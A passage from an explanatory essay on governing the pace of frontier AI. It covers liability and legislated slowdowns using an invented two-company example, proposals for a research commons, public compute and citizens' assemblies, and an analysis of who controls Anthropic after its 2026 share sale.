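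Liability could also discourage racing without any agreement between companies. If the threat of lawsuits made racing $4 billion more expensive, Larkfield would earn more by slowing down, no matter what Northgate did. But a company can't pay out more than it owns. If Larkfield were worth $500 billion and caused $5 trillion of damage, its victims could recover at most a tenth of their losses. Lawsuits would do even less about a catastrophe that left nobody to sue, so safety researchers have good reason to want inspections beforehand as well as liability.

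Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure talks about AI safety until Washington has better leadership. Hanley also co-wrote the 2024 roadmap for breaking up Big Tech's power over AI. He evidently sees no contradiction between more competition and some lawful discussion of safety among the companies.

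### Terms that both groups could accept

A slowdown could serve both groups if Congress imposed it, since a company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its rivals. Suppose Congress fined any company that broke a safety limit $4 billion. If Northgate complied, Larkfield would earn $9 billion after the fine by breaking the limit and $10 billion by complying. If Northgate broke the limit, Larkfield would earn $2 billion by breaking it too and $3 billion by complying. Neither company would need to trust the other or discuss its plans with it.

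The limit should cover only the development of more dangerous models. Larkfield and Northgate could still undercut each other on the models they already sell, and any agreement on prices or customers would stay illegal. The hospital might still pay more than it would have in a race, because Northgate's better model would arrive later. But trailing companies could develop models up to the limit, and their competition should lower the price of existing abilities. That could make a slowdown cheaper for customers than an agreement between the two leaders.

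Newcomers would need protection too. Small developers should be exempt until their models approach the danger level, and established companies should have no vote on whether a newcomer's model is safe. The law should also say in advance what starts a slowdown and what ends it. Otherwise, to protect its lead, Larkfield could lobby to keep a temporary limit long after researchers had dealt with the danger.

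The critics could still pursue their remedies. Regulators could keep blocking mergers during a slowdown, and could separate cloud companies from model developers so that no company had to report on its own training. But such break-ups would take years, and Amodei fears serious damage within 6 to 12 months. So safety rules would probably have to come first, with a guarantee that companies couldn't use them as a defence in unrelated competition cases.

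*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have joined calls for a bill on AI's dangers. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. If he vetoed a bill, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in each house to override him.

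## Proposals for public ownership and public decision-making

A law that slowed AI companies down would still leave them owning the best models. Some people want the public to have its own means of building advanced AI or to decide how quickly anyone may build it. Anthropic has instead made internal changes to who controls the company.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who pays | What power moves |
|---|---|---|---|
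| Research commons | Scientists and their funders | Governments, philanthropists and companies | The ability to do frontier research outside the AI companies |
| Public compute | A public agency or university | Mostly taxpayers | Access to chips |
| Global citizens' assembly | People who represent the world's population | Technology companies at first, then governments and the UN | Authority over the pace and purpose of AI |
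| Anthropic's trust and founders' share | The trustees and seven co-founders | Investors | Control of the company, which investors would otherwise have |

### A research commons

Konwinski objects to a few companies deciding who may work on the best models, and wants scientists from many institutions to share a research commons. The commons would give them frontier-scale compute, access to leading models and support staff.

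He takes the internet as his example. Telecom and computing companies had reasons to close off the early network. But Vint Cerf helped develop protocols that let networks communicate, and Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it. Entrepreneurs could then start companies without asking permission.

Chips are harder to share than protocols. Millions of people can use one protocol at once, but while one team trains a model on 10,000 chips, nobody else can use them. A committee would have to choose between projects, and a scientist it turned down would be waiting for permission again. Konwinski doesn't say who would sit on the committee. If one government paid most of the bill, its officials could pressure the committee, so several funders would be safer than one.

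The cost would be very high. Konwinski says that a frontier model costs billions of dollars to train, and companies have to keep producing new ones. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's contracts commit it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months from the end of September 2026. The $500 million programme that ten foundations announced in 2025 would cover those payments for about two and a half days.

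Konwinski accepts that a commons could not match the largest companies' budgets, but he hopes scarcity would push its scientists towards new designs and safety techniques that the companies overlook. DeepSeek's cheap models make this more believable. But Larkfield, the invented AI company, could copy any training method the commons published and, as with open weights, use it on far more chips. Safety researchers might welcome this if the method made models safer, but critics of Big Tech would have less reason to.

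Governments already pay for AI computing on a smaller scale. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the country's national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model trained on a public supercomputer. They documented its training data, which makes the model easier to audit than most open models. In 2024 the US began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource, and Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies contributed some of the computing.

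In 2021, while a federal task force was planning the American scheme, the AI Now Institute warned that public money for shared computing could flow back to the big cloud companies. Buying chips raises the same problem. The Swiss supercomputer, for example, runs on thousands of Nvidia chips. If a government spent $600 million on Nvidia chips at the company's usual margin of about 75%, Nvidia would keep about $450 million after the cost of making them. Buying chips would still give the public more control than renting them, because no cloud company could later raise the rent or end the contract, but it would not reduce Nvidia's power.

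### A citizens' assembly to set the pace

Scientists in a well-funded commons would still not have the right to decide how fast everyone else develops AI. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes giving that decision to a citizens' assembly independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, wrote the September essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador.

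Landemore and Tang describe two linked races, one between companies and one between the US and China. American companies and officials resist binding rules by saying that China would win if they slowed down. Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them could leave and catch a hare alone. Each hunter would rather share the stag, and leaves only out of fear that the others will leave first.

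Whether Larkfield slows down depends on how much it trusts its rival, Northgate. If the risk of disaster cuts the profit from racing alone to $9 billion, Larkfield does best to slow down whenever Northgate does. But Larkfield can't be sure what Northgate will do, and slowing down is the better choice only if it thinks there is more than a 75% chance that Northgate will slow down too. An inspector who raised Larkfield's confidence from 60% to 80% could therefore end the race without any fine.

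Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let outside evaluators in. Landemore and Tang argue that evaluators who are brought in by the companies and apply the companies' own limits can't reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. They propose a witness that every side finds credible. But an assembly of ordinary citizens couldn't find a hidden data centre by itself. It could decide the limits, but would still need inspectors to tell it whether anyone had broken them.

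The stag hunt comparison also assumes that governments would prefer a shared slowdown to victory. Donald Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). A president who means that literally would prefer winning to a shared slowdown, and a witness would not change that preference.

Citizens' assemblies normally choose their members by lottery so that they resemble the wider population. The OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, according to DemocracyNext's *AI governance*. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), Landemore, Tang and Andrew Sorota called for randomly chosen citizens to help govern AI.

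If a world parliament of 1,000 members were chosen by lottery, it would have about 180 Indians, 170 Chinese and only 40 Americans, although American companies own most of the world's AI compute. A lottery makes members hard to bribe in advance, but it can't protect a Chinese member from her government when she goes home. The organisers would also have a lot of influence, because they would choose the experts and the reading material.

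### How an assembly's decisions could bind anyone

Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, set out a fuller process in August, with three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should do, what it should never do and who should govern it. This produces a draft within months.
2. People discuss and revise the draft with one another online, with AI systems as facilitators.
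3. Countries hold local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, which the UN would convene, then approves, changes or replaces the text.

Landemore asks the companies to put real resources into the process, and governments to fund the later assemblies and promise to act on the results. Like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the outcome would not be enforceable in court, but campaigners could cite it and governments that ignored it would damage their reputations. She expects that countries and companies that refused to take part would lose access to joint safety research and to favourable deals on chips.

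The threat over chips is weak, because American companies control most of them. The assembly would have to rely on the US to punish others, and could do little if the US itself refused.

Starting with the companies' chatbots also makes the process less independent than the September essay requires. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 leading models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person surveyed, and some were more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. If such models summarised everyone's answers, the summaries could make the world's opinions look closer to the models' answers than they are. Landemore wants to check several models against one another and have people correct the result in the later stages.

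An assembly with a narrower job might have more effect. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that assemblies could set limits on officials before an emergency and review their conduct afterwards. An American assembly could have decided before June 2026 how long officials may block a model and what reasons they must publish. Congress could then have written those rules into law, and a court could have enforced them against the ban on Anthropic's models.

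### What happened when companies asked the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training an AI model. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. About half of the ideas in the resulting text overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. Anthropic trained a test model on the public version, and in some areas the test model's answers were less biased than the standard model's.

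This is good evidence that ordinary people can produce rules that developers can use, but much weaker evidence that developers will use them. Landemore points out that a small team at Anthropic wrote the new constitution the company published in January 2026, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself. Reaching people was not the obstacle, since the year before Anthropic had used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week.

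Other companies have run similar exercises. Meta brought together nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries in 2022 to discuss harassment in virtual reality, and OpenAI later funded ten teams to develop ways to collect public views. In each case the company chose the subject and was free to ignore the results.

Assemblies that governments or civic groups organise can ask less convenient questions. *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, a series from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, reports that Canadian assemblies recommended a regulator for digital services and more openness about automated decisions. Such openness would have helped the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of benefit fraud. But the series also includes warnings that online participation can attract many people and still change nothing if no institution commits to the results.

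The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation, and favours more attention to lasting democratic publics. Trade unions, parties and campaign groups can keep up the pressure year after year, as a company's lobbyists do, whereas an assembly disbands after a few months.

Polls already show that Americans are uneasy about AI. In five polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. An assembly could go further and decide how much to slow down, after its members had heard about the possible downsides of delay.

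### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has tried to build a public purpose into the company. Like OpenAI, it is a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and its directors must also consider the people the company affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it sold shares to the public, sets out who can vote on what. Zinner adds the number of directors and the suppliers' stakes after the November sale.

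| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Four of the seven seats on the board |
| A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the other three seats and settles most other matters |
| Ordinary shareholders, including the founders | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| Amazon (14.6% of the stock) and Google (13.4%) | No general vote |
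| Employees other than the founders, through a special class of stock | Votes on certain limited matters |

The founders' 50.1% comes from a single share with no claim on profits. Each founder also owns about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Together the founders own about 10% of the company, which will fall to about 2% if they all keep their pledge to give away 80% of their stock.

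Four of the seven founders are enough to use the 50.1%, because the founders decide by majority how to cast the special share. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, as few as two people could control it, if the same majority rule applied to the last three.

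The case for this arrangement is that investors may not share the company's purpose. Suppose Anthropic wanted to delay a profitable model for another six months of safety tests, and investors stood to lose $20 billion. In most listed companies, they could vote out the directors. At Anthropic, the founders can outvote them in elections for three board seats, and the trust fills the other four.

But the same votes would protect the founders if they wanted to skip the tests. Neither shareholders nor the public could stop them. The trust's four directors could, if they knew about the danger and were willing to act. Outsiders can't vote the trustees out, because the trustees choose their own successors and can serve any number of one-year terms.

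Safety researchers have doubted the trust's power for years. In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, AI Lab Watch complained that shareholders could apparently overrule the trust under terms Anthropic hadn't published. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if employees join them, and that it will run Anthropic once enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its four current trustees are a health charity's chief executive, a national security expert, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve.

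Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, sees more danger in guardians whom nobody can remove. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, describes a paper by Fried and Idan Reiter about two earlier cases. When independent directors at Ben & Jerry's tried to stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee, Unilever, which owned Ben & Jerry's, gave the licensee permanent rights. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, reportedly in part over safety. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

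Fried preferred Anthropic's arrangement as it stood in June, when a large enough majority of investors could end the trust, because that threat would keep the trustees from going too far. Many safety researchers would regard the same threat as the main defect. OpenAI's experience supports part of both views. Its board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, but couldn't use it over the objections of the people who did the work. If AI did most of that work, the staff would no longer have such a veto, and trustees might find a chief executive easier to dismiss, though if the AI obeyed only him, he might be better able to ignore them.

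### Whether the company's structure can resist money

Investors can also apply pressure without votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets and that Broadcom offers $42 billion of chip financing at 9% interest. Zinner points out that having such rights doesn't mean any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Still, a company that owes tens of billions of dollars a year for compute has a strong reason to release its next model on time, regardless of who elects its board.

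AI Now published its report on corporate structure on 19 November. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, compares Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and finds that they resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest". "Any" is probably too strong, since Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude put it in conflict with the US government, a powerful customer. But one decision against its financial interest doesn't show that a company will make another, and Anthropic's need for money has grown.

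In *Coming Soon*, Lévesque (2026) also expects stock market listings to create new openings for shareholder activism. At Anthropic, activists will have to rely on lawsuits and financial disclosures more than on votes because, as the company warns, ordinary shareholders generally can't affect the outcome of a vote. Under Delaware law, a shareholder with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue to make its directors balance profit with their wider duties. A pension fund could easily meet that threshold, but a worker whose employer used Claude to dismiss her could meet it only if she were rich.

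Anthropic has also put about 5% of its stock into its own Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on 20 November, the stake was worth about $75 billion, far more than any foundation has offered for a research commons. But the shares carry no general vote, so the fund could spread some of Anthropic's wealth without giving the public any control over its models.

### Which proposals have support from both groups

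Both groups have campaigned over who controls AI companies. In 2025, Public Citizen and prominent AI safety researchers separately pressed officials to keep OpenAI under its nonprofit. Both groups could also support demands for disclosure. In October, loops (2026) asked Anthropic in *Anthropic's corporate structure* to publish the agreement that governs its trust, and Lévesque's report looks for ways to hold companies to their stated missions. Neither demand implies support for giving seven founders most of the votes.

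Members of both the AI ethics and AI safety groups signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which calls for democratic authority, so public decision-making has support from both in principle. But signing it did not commit them to a global assembly, and Landemore and Tang's version of one is still a suggestion.

The research commons' main supporters are scientists who want to use it. Konwinski says that at a meeting called Open Frontier, researchers from universities and companies resolved to build one. To win over safety researchers, its supporters would have to say which dangerous results the commons would keep private. Critics of Big Tech would want to know who owns the machines.
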